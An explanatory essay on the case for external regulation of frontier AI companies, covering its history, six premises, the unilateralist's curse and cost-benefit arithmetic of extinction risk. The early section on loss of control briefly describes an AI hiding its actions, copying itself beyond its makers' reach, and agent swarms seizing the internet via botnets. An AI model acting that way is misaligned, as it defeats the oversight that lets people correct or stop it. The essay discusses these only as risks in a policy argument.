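# The case for outside control of AI builders: its history, its premises and the objections

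## What the argument claims

Advocates of outside control of AI builders argue that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence should not decide how much danger to everyone else is acceptable, because they profit from the technology, want to see it built and compete to build it first. The advocates want someone else to set the limits and have the power to enforce them. They include academics, campaigners and, since 2023, the heads of several of these companies. Opponents doubt that the builders are that unreliable, or that governments would do better.

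People made the same argument long before AI. Exploding boilers killed so many passengers on American steamboats that Congress passed an inspection law in 1838 and, when that proved weak, a stricter one in 1852. In 1946 American officials proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, recounts how that plan and similar plans for aviation failed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to prevent harm. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules for their own experiments in genetic engineering, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to stop the work and then to resume it. The AI version of the argument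 entered mainstream politics in 2023. In May of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke the licences (Wheeler 2023, *The three challenges of AI regulation*).

### The danger in question

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. The American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of them say publicly that they expect to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. The word recently gained a confusing second meaning. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an era. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out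 in *AISN #83* that the phrase therefore covers any AI in American official documents.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. When ordinary software goes wrong, somebody notices the fault and then repairs the program or switches it off. Either step could fail with a sufficiently capable AI system, which might hide what it is doing or copy itself to machines that its makers cannot reach. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the fear as a sequence in which an AI first reaches human or superhuman ability in all areas and then escapes human control. In the November 2026 memo *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly well-meaning system might be beyond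 control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Loss of control over AI need not lead to either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a loss of control for as long as nobody could stop the swarm, but humanity would survive it. AI can also pose an existential risk without a loss of control, since a person could use a system that follows instructions to design a plague. The argument for outside control covers both loss of control and deliberate misuse, though its advocates mostly have loss of control in mind.

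### Outside control and self-regulation

Outside control, or an external guardrail, is a limit on a builder that someone else sets and enforces, and that the builder cannot waive or rewrite. Self-regulation means limits that a firm or an industry sets for itself and can change by itself.

British embryo research is clearly under outside control. A laboratory needs a licence, and the law forbids experiments on an embryo more than fourteen days after fertilisation, even if the laboratory's director thinks that day fifteen would be harmless. Anthropic's decision in autumn 2026 to delay training its next model by six weeks was clearly self-regulation. The delay may have been wise, but it was still self-regulation because the company chose it and could have ended it at any time.

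Suppose a firm chooses and pays an auditor to examine its safety measures. The auditor may still write a damning report, so the firm does not control the whole arrangement. But it need not hire the same auditor again, and unless someone else has set the terms, it also decides what the auditor may examine and who reads the report. Six AI companies have promised the White House audits of roughly this kind. They are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with no date set for finishing the work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

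An audit by outsiders is best classed as self-regulation if the company can cancel it. This is true regardless of who pays, since companies on the stock market also choose and pay their financial auditors, but they may not skip the audit or write the accounting rules. Anthropic has volunteered to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei asks governments to require the same of other companies. If a law required Anthropic to keep its evaluators, they would become part of an outside control, even if their work stayed the same.

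Industry bodies are also hard to classify as either self-regulation or outside control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another under government supervision. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that the leading companies are discussing one. Its rules would come from outside any single firm, but the industry as a whole would be making its own rules, except where a government had to approve them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, thinks government oversight is enough to make the model work, while Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, allows such bodies only a narrow role beside public regulation.

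In December 2026 frontier AI in the United States is mostly self-regulated. Congress has passed no law on it, and the federal government relies on the companies' September accord with the White House, which creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). California and a few other states have laws, chiefly about disclosure, and a company that causes harm through carelessness can still be taken to court. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on the makers of the most capable models. China regulates AI at home. No international body has authority over any frontier developer, although Washington has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. American policy has also been unsteady. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describe leaders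 who switch between promoting AI, leaving it to the industry and demanding strict approval before release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of limits within hours of one another on 30 November, and observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

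### The six premises

Few writers set out the whole argument in order. Put step by step, it runs as follows.

1. *Builders gain from risks that others bear.* Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing sketched a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. Builders would of course die in an extinction too. The premise is that they take a large share of the gain and a tiny share of the risk.

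2. *Their motives bias their judgment of those risks.* This is a claim about belief, and it accuses nobody of lying. The motives go beyond money. Private technological ambition, the drive to build a technology for profit, fame, power or the achievement itself, may lead a sincere founder to rate the danger lower than a disinterested person would on the same evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would not leave the pace of AI to Amodei even on the assumption that Amodei's concern is genuine.

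3. *Rivalry punishes restraint.* A company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, Thomas argues, and may then lose the investors whose money it needs for the next model. A builder with perfect motives and perfect judgment would face the same penalty. Amodei accepts that this race to the bottom is real but thinks that a leading company can partly reverse it, by making safety something that recruits and customers look for.

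4. *Their promises of restraint do not hold.* This is a claim about the record. Thomas's example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and gave its competitors' speed as the reason. Rivalry is the usual explanation when a promise fails, though a promise can also fail because nobody outside is able to check it.

5. *Correction after the harm comes too late.* Much of product safety works backwards. A car kills people, a court awards damages and the manufacturer repairs the next model. That requires survivors who can sue and a manufacturer who can still fix the product. Extinction would leave neither, and a lasting loss of control might leave only the survivors.

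6. *An outside authority would do better.* Better, that is, than the builders' own restraint, once the authority's mistakes and costs have gone into the account. Nobody needs to show that it would be perfect.

The first four premises give largely separate reasons for one intermediate claim, that the builders' restraint is unreliable. Proof that AI executives judge risk soberly, for example, would answer premise 2 but would not address rivalry. Premise 5 is about timing. Without it, a society could let the builders carry on and rely on the courts, which are also an outside control, to deal with any harm afterwards. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for the harm they carelessly cause but denies that liability alone can ensure safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses the passage in which he says this.

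Premise 6 is the only one that concerns the authority, and the argument needs it. Suppose, for illustration, that builders left to themselves run a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a disinterested judge would accept 1 per cent at most. Premises 1 to 5 explain how such a gap could arise and why nobody should wait for it to close, but they do not establish the chance of catastrophe under an authority. If that chance is 2 per cent, the argument succeeds, provided the burden of the controls does not outweigh the added safety. If it is 7 per cent, the argument fails even though its claims about the builders are still true.

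The higher figure is plausible. An authority might know too little to judge what it approves. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked for 2022, so most of the expertise is in the firms. The authority might also fall to regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the regulated industry or some firms in it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, already makes that charge against Amodei's proposals, which he thinks impose costs that large companies can absorb and start-ups cannot. An authority might also hold back careful companies while careless ones abroad carried on. Amodei's own case against stopping AI development rests partly on the fear that authoritarian states would develop the technology first. Officials might also want the technology for their own purposes. Karpf asked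 who should set the pace of frontier AI development, and ruling out Amodei does not establish who should.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who accept all six premises can still disagree about what follows, because "outside control" covers demands of very different size.

The mildest conclusion is that builders need oversight. Outsiders can inspect their work, publish the findings and punish violations, but builders don't need permission to proceed. Examples include compulsory audits and legally required evaluators inside companies.

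A stronger conclusion is that builders need permission. Prior approval forbids an activity until an authority has judged it safe enough, so a builder who has had no answer may not go ahead. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have worked this way. Amodei moved some way towards it in November 2026 by suggesting that government should be able to block the training or release of a model, though this is weaker than requiring builders to ask first.

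The argument's strongest conclusion is that builders should not own the technology at all. OpenAI began as a partial version of this. Its founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought that structure the most trustworthy for building human-level AI, and its articles of incorporation still rule out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cites those words against the company's later plans. A nonprofit removes shareholders' claim on the profits but leaves the same people in charge of the technology. The full version would hand the technology to a public or international body, as the planners of 1946 had in mind for atomic energy.

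Different premises support different conclusions. Premise 5 is the strongest reason to require permission rather than oversight alone, since an inspector who reports after a model's release may report too late. Premises 1 and 2 support going further, to ownership, because a licence does not change the builder's gains or motives. Each step also makes premise 6 harder to satisfy. An authority that oversees builders has to notice trouble, while one that licenses them has to recognise safety in advance, and its errors either keep something useful from the public or let something dangerous through. An authority that owns the technology has to be able to build it, and a state that builds AI has gains, ambitions and foreign rivals of its own, so premises 1 to 3 then apply to the state.

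## Distrust of the builders' motives and judgment

The suspicion that builders' motives distort their judgment of danger is much older than the AI industry. Writers who shared it have blamed profit, the love of power, curiosity and the wish to escape responsibility. Few of them asked for a regulator. Their proposals ranged from privately refusing to help to destroying every machine on earth.

### Butler and Wiener

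In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a famous English novelist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*. He argued that machines were evolving as animals had, only much faster, and would one day hold supremacy over the earth. People would survive, becoming to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and might live more comfortably than before. Butler blamed the whole "infatuated race" rather than inventors or manufacturers, and said it would like nothing better than to see two steam engines breed. He wanted every machine destroyed at once. The letter is at least half a joke, but Butler ends by arguing seriously that if people say they cannot do without machines, this proves they have already lost control.

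Norbert Wiener made the charge more specific. He returned to it for seventeen years, blaming different people and trying different remedies.

When a researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he refused publicly in *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He distrusted soldiers and officials, and had concluded from the history of the atomic bomb that a scientist in such work ends by giving unlimited power to the people he least trusts with it. His personal remedy was to publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. He is an awkward ally for advocates of outside control, because he also wrote that "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". He was claiming for scientists the kind of discretion that those advocates want to take away from builders.

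In his introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener also raised concerns about the profit motive. He expected automatic machinery to do to routine mental work what the steam shovel had done to digging, and he objected to letting the market judge the change by the money it saved. He no longer thought that refusal would help. If scrupulous researchers suppressed the new techniques, they would only leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This argument holds even if only a few engineers are venal, provided that the conscientious ones withdraw. He could suggest only explaining the work to the public and keeping to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He had only a very slight hope that the good would outweigh the harm.

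By 1949 Wiener was looking for someone to hand the technology to. A large corporation had asked his advice on automatic control, and he had turned it down because he expected factories without workers to cause disastrous unemployment. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* that year, he offered to back the American car workers' union if it tried to suppress the machines, or if it took part in making them and secured the profits for an organisation that served labour. He knew of no industrial group that was both honest enough for the task and strong enough to keep the results in its own hands.

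Wiener considered studying automata out of curiosity a legitimate use of human intelligence. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he called the dangerous kind of builder a "gadget worshiper". This is an engineer, or an organiser of engineers, who is impatient with people because they are undependable and delights in machines because they never talk back. He also wants to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to chance, to his superiors or to a device that looks objective. Wiener compared this to mixing blank cartridges with the live ones given to a firing squad, so that each man can hope he killed nobody. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case. He did not propose an institution to restrain such people. He called using great powers for base purposes a sin, and warned from old legends that sorcery also harms the sorcerer.

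Wiener knew gadget worshipers best from his own world of free enterprise, but he found the same type under communism, with different slogans. He traced the trouble to the search for power, which people can pursue in a ministry or an army at least as easily as in a company. Replacing private profit with public ownership would therefore not solve it. His argument is a reason to limit anyone who builds powerful machines, including states.

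### Oppenheimer, Weizenbaum and Joy

The best-known confession of a builder's motive also comes from a government programme. On 13 April 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, testified at the hearing on his security clearance. He said that scientists who come across a "technically sweet" idea build it first and leave the debate over its use until they have made it work.

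J. Robert Oppenheimer was explaining why scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb had changed. In October 1949 a committee he chaired had advised against an all-out effort to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon a danger to humanity as a whole. The committee had an uncertain design in mind, and by early 1951 physicists had a much better idea. According to the transcript in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the committee's later reports on the programme never again mentioned the moral and political issues. The bomb was no safer in 1951 than in 1949, so a change in the danger does not explain the change in advice.

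The pleasure of a good design may be only part of the explanation. Later in the same testimony, Oppenheimer said that with the technical knowledge of 1951, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should then have recommended going ahead at full speed. A design that worked for American physicists would also work for Soviet ones, so rivalry explains the change about as well as technical sweetness does. The episode also weakens the case for state control, because the scientists had urged restraint and President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, before the better design existed. Profit plays no part in Oppenheimer's account, and he proposed no remedy.

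Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that programming itself was a temptation to power. In "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that the programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver" and commands troops more obedient than any emperor's. He would have been astonished if this power did not corrupt as power does elsewhere. His example was the compulsive programmer, who has to keep testing his own power and craves control and certainty. Weizenbaum saw no sharp break between this programmer's motives and those of modern scientists and engineers in general.

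Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refrain from some kinds of work. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of his book, says the book's purpose is to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that scientists ought not to do certain research. In an earlier article he had suggested rejecting any project that a civilised person should be disgusted even to contemplate, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, rightly finds this weaker than Weizenbaum's general case for moral limits on science. Interfaces between brains and computers now let some paralysed people type. The test also leaves the decision to the researcher's conscience, although Weizenbaum had just described researchers' judgment as open to corruption.

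Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, combined most of these motives in a 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics might lead to human extinction, and he blamed the desire to know, large financial rewards and global competition. He observed that governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies to sell. Yet his example of unstoppable momentum was a government program, the Manhattan Project, whose scientists carried on after Germany surrendered even though they had started because they feared a German bomb.

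Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He wanted verification like that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and a code of conduct under which scientists would blow the whistle even if they would suffer greatly for it. This is closer to outside control than anything in Wiener or Weizenbaum, because verification requires someone other than the builder to do the checking. A founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, replied fiercely in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, which places Joy in a centuries-old line of theocrats and autocrats who attacked the search for knowledge.

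### From a bad motive to a bad outcome

None of these writers measured whether builders with worse motives do more harm. They offered examples and character sketches, but an accurate sketch of a bad motive does not establish a bad result. Adam Smith gave the classic reason for doubt in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply our dinner out of self-interest rather than benevolence. A company that cares only about money may still make a safe product if customers refuse dangerous ones. Greed could even make an AI company careful, since a frightening accident might destroy its stock market value.

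Smith's argument works well for bread because customers can taste it and, if it is bad, go to another baker. An AI company's customers can tell whether a model's answers are useful, but not whether its training left a small chance that it will one day escape control, and most of the people an escape would hurt are not customers. Smith also wanted legislators to be suspicious of any commercial regulation that merchants proposed and to examine it at length, because the merchants' interest is never exactly the same as the public's. That warning applies to AI executives who propose rules for their own industry.

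Another defence of the builders is that talk about their motives is *ad hominem*, because it attacks the speaker instead of answering the claim. If a company publishes a mathematical proof about its system, the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. This is a good objection wherever outsiders can check the claim, but often they can't. When a company announces that it searched an unreleased model for signs of deception and found nothing serious, the public has only the company's word for it. The company's interests then matter for the same reason that a court wants to know whether a witness stands to gain from the verdict. They lower the confidence the statement deserves, though they don't make it false, and they lower it most where outsiders can see least. A builder who resents the suspicion can respond by opening the evidence to people who don't share its motives.

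Good motives can also lead to bad results. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which an elderly couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. The wish is not wicked, but in Wiener's reading magic is dangerous because it grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for.

### When every builder means well

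In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia because he thought a few could do little harm and would be good to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Their restraint did not prevent the damage, because one release was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate a problem that arises even when no one is selfish. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if they honestly judge that it will do more good than harm, but all of them sometimes misjudge. If the step is harmful, the person most likely to take it is the one who overrates it most, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of people.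 Such steps therefore happen too often. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the value of the prize.

The arithmetic is short. Let the true value of a project be −1, so that the world would be better off without it. Each builder's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of the other builders' errors. A builder proceeds if the estimate is above zero, which happens when the error is larger than 1. The probability of that is 0.16, so a single builder goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With several builders, the project stays undone only if all of them hold back. For *N* builders who each proceed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one proceeds is

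1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each of five builders has a 0.84 probability of holding back, all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so at least one goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. With ten builders the figure is 82 per cent. All the builders in this example are honest and altruistic, and their estimates are right on average.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The builders could pool their information. They could act only when their estimate of a project's value is well above zero, by a margin that should grow with the number of builders. Or they could leave the decision to a vote or to some existing authority. In the worked example, a majority of the five would approve the harmful project only 3 per cent of the time. The biologists behind the Asilomar meeting applied a remedy of this kind in 1974, when they suspended some of their experiments although no regulator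 forced them to. The curse is thus an argument for deciding jointly, and it supports outside control only if some builder would refuse to join the agreement or would break it.

It also creates two difficulties for outside control. National laws may just move the problem from builders to countries, because the builders can work in whichever country views the project most favourably. The same arithmetic also applies to vetoes. If a project is worth +1 and needs the consent of five authorities whose errors are like those of the builders, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time.

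The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for AI companies, which hire one another's staff and read the same research. If all five made exactly the same error, the harmful project would go ahead 16 per cent of the time instead of 58. If half of the variance in their estimates came from a common source, the figure would be about 41 per cent. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes voting a less effective remedy. When all five share the same error, a vote counts one opinion five times, and the builders approve the project in 16 per cent of cases rather than 3.

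A shared bias does more damage. Suppose that ambition adds 1 to every builder's estimate, while the rest of each error stays independent. Each builder then proceeds half of the time, and at least one of the five proceeds 97 per cent of the time. A vote among them approves the harmful project half of the time. Voting cannot remove a bias that all the builders share, so someone without it has to take part in the decision. The old complaint about motives and the newer one about honest error both support this conclusion.

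The main objection to deferring to the group is that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and accept that the world might be no better off if everyone had always deferred. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also allow that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference.

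That last point makes the objection weaker for AI than for science in general. Semmelweis and Tubman acted against social pressure, but a frontier developer has investors, customers and admirers who reward it for going ahead, so the curse has little excess caution to offset. Others could also recover from most of the mistakes that mavericks made.

### Whether the executives mean their warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon gave up a well-paid job at Anthropic to warn that AI might end humanity. Some commentators treat warnings from inside the industry as advertising. The finance columnist Matt Levine has repeatedly pointed out that saying AI is so powerful it might end the world is a very good sales pitch for Sam Altman. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, quotes Levine but disagrees about the motive. He thinks the insiders believe what they say, though he sees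 no reason for anyone else to. He argues that most people in AI safety belong to the Rationalist community, an internet movement devoted to clearer thinking, and have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

If he is right, a shared error makes their estimates of the danger much too high. But he supports this mainly by comparing the movement to Scientology and agreeing that it is a cult. The *ad hominem* objection is strong here, because anyone can examine the published arguments for the danger without knowing who the writers' friends are.

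A week later Karpf turned to Dario Amodei, whom he considers sincere and therefore better than Altman or Elon Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. He also distrusts the outside evaluators Amodei has invited in. He expects them either to earn as much as Anthropic's staff, with money from funders who have a stake in the company, or to earn a fifth as much and eventually apply for a job there.

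The point about evaluators is strong because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives. The point about the listing is weaker, because an executive who cared only about money would take the company public, but so would one who sincerely believed that the most careful company has to stay ahead and needs capital to do so. Anthropic's later training delay is some evidence of concern.

Sincerity matters a good deal in deciding whether to believe a warning. Someone who gives up a salary to deliver one deserves more credence than someone who is selling shares, even if Karpf is right that Coxon will soon find another well-paid job in AI safety. But sincerity matters much less in deciding who should be in charge. The five builders in the worked example are all sincere. Sincerity may even make an executive more reckless. Karpf believes that Altman, Musk and Amodei have each convinced themselves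 that the fate of humanity depends on their own company getting there first, and someone who believes that has a stronger reason to hurry than someone who only wants to be rich.

Distrust of the builders also weakens one argument for controlling them. If the executives are lying about the danger, or have frightened themselves for no good reason, there may be less danger to control. A critic who dismisses their judgment cannot cite their warnings as proof that AI threatens human survival, and has to find other evidence. Karpf's position is consistent, because he does not expect superintelligence to kill anyone. He fears instead that the companies will make everything worse in a rush towards an imaginary future.

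He is no more confident in the government that would have to restrain them. He would have pressed for strong regulation under a President Kamala Harris, but he expects no sensible AI policy from the Trump administration. He hopes instead for local campaigns against data centres, which would slow the industry down, and for the collapse of what he regards as a financial bubble. In 1949 Wiener likewise found it easier to name the people he would not trust with automatic machinery than anyone he would.

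## Private gain and risk borne by everyone

A builder with decent motives and sound judgment may still take a risk that is far too large from everyone else's point of view. Economists have a standard explanation for this, which assumes only an ordinary desire for profit.

### Externalities and public goods

The British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), observed that industrialists generally care only about the private net product of an investment, which is what they themselves gain from it. The social net product also counts the effects on everyone else. The two differ when a firm, while serving a paying customer, also helps or harms other people who can't be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. The encyclopedia article *Pigovian tax* lists some of his examples, such as a factory that deprives a crowded neighbourhood of light and health, and the sale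 of alcohol, which obliges the public to pay for more police and prisons. Pigou concluded that the right interference with the market could make a country richer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that he never used the word "externality". Economists nonetheless trace the idea to him, and they call a tax that makes a firm pay for harming outsiders a Pigouvian tax.

In one of his cases, a tenant farmer whose lease is about to end has a reason to take as much out of the soil as he can, because someone else will have the poor harvests. Landlords can protect themselves by writing better leases, but future generations, who are in the landlord's position, cannot negotiate.

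*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies Pigou's reasoning to AI systems that hackers might break into. Suppose outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar a break-in costs the firm deploying the AI. The best choice for society is the one the firm would make if its own losses were 1 + *e* times as large. A firm that ignores outsiders' losses will deploy at least as much AI as is best for society, and often more. The value of *e* might be 1 or 2 for an ordinary data breach, but it would be in the thousands for an extinction.

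Paul Samuelson explained in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) why markets supply too little of what economists call public goods. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can eat it, so bakers can sell each loaf to whoever wants it most. A flood barrier, by contrast, protects everyone behind it at once. It should be built higher as long as the extra height is worth more to all of them together than it costs. But a private seller would struggle to collect what the barrier is worth to them, because each resident can understate its value and hope that the neighbours will pay.

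Safety from extinction is a public good that protects people in every country, including countries that contributed nothing, and everyone born later. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If a life is worth $1 million, the measure is worth $8 trillion to the 8 billion people now alive. Portugal, with roughly 10 million people, would get $10 billion of that benefit, which is less than the cost, so it would not buy the measure alone. The United States, with about 340 million, would get $340 billion and should buy it even if nobody else helped. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future. A large state therefore has much better incentives than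 a firm, although it may still leave foreigners and future generations out of its calculation.

### A trillion-dollar firm and a 1 per cent risk

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If people would each pay up to $10,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying, the implied value of a life is $1 million. That figure is only an illustration, and US agencies use about $10 million.

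A firm worth $1 trillion might expect to gain $200 billion from a project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Extinction would wipe out the firm's value, so its expected financial loss would be 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That would leave an expected profit of $190 billion, so the firm would go ahead. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, the total is $8,000 trillion, and the expected loss to everyone is 1 per cent of that, or $80 trillion, which is 400 times the $200 billion gain.

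The firm would refuse only if the chance of extinction were above 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of $1 trillion is $200 billion. If the firm's gain is the only benefit, the project is good for humanity only when the chance is below 0.0025 per cent, or 1 in 40,000, which is $200 billion divided by $8,000 trillion.

| Chance of extinction | Firm's expected loss | Firm's choice | Expected loss of life | Best choice for everyone |
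|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 million | Proceed | $80 billion | Proceed |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Proceed | $8 trillion | Stop |
| 1% | $10 billion | Proceed | $80 trillion | Stop |
| 10% | $100 billion | Proceed | $800 trillion | Stop |
| 30% | $300 billion | Stop | $2,400 trillion | Stop |

Private and social choices conflict when the risk is between 0.0025 and 20 per cent, and agree outside that range. Many published estimates of the danger from AI fall within it. The economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

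A Pigouvian tax would charge the firm for the expected deaths. At a risk of 0.002 per cent the tax would be $160 billion, and the firm would pay it and go ahead. At 1 per cent it would be $80 trillion, 80 times what the firm is worth, so the tax would amount to a ban. Liability law could not do this, since a court cannot take more than the firm has. But someone has to estimate the probability before setting the tax, and an authority that mistook a 1 per cent risk for 0.002 per cent would let the project go ahead.

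### How much risk growth could justify

A gain of $200 billion is tiny compared with the rapid growth for everybody, and perhaps much longer lives, that AI's promoters expect. Jones, who teaches at Stanford, has calculated how much extinction risk such benefits could justify if someone were choosing for everyone.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) begins with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He admits that the 1 per cent is made up. From standard American estimates, he values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. One more year of AI then brings a gain of 10 per cent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 per cent (a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption), so it is worth carrying on. As people grow richer, though, a year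 of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. When it is worth ten times as much, the expected loss also reaches 10 per cent, and it is time to stop.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Under what economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. It is then best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and gives humanity a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. Many economists think that extra consumption loses its appeal faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. They describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion above 1, the value for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 per cent from the outset,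 and on any of these assumptions the AI should never run.

In a fuller model, Jones supposes that AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a single risk of extinction at the start. With a coefficient of 2, humanity's total welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, in arbitrary units, if everyone survives. The risk is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. With a coefficient of 3, the limit is 1.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent, because people near the ceiling on welfare gain little from consuming more.

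Longer lives make much more difference, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, welfare with AI rises to 458 and the limit to 29 per cent. If Jones also gives the future more weight, the limit rises above 90 per cent.

These limits may be too high. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. His models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. An online extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause, and its corrected code shows that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

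Growiec and Prettner (2025, revised April 2026) find a far stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, the coefficient is 1.5, and benefits count for 3 per cent less with each year of delay. Someone choosing for everyone's benefit should then accept AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent.

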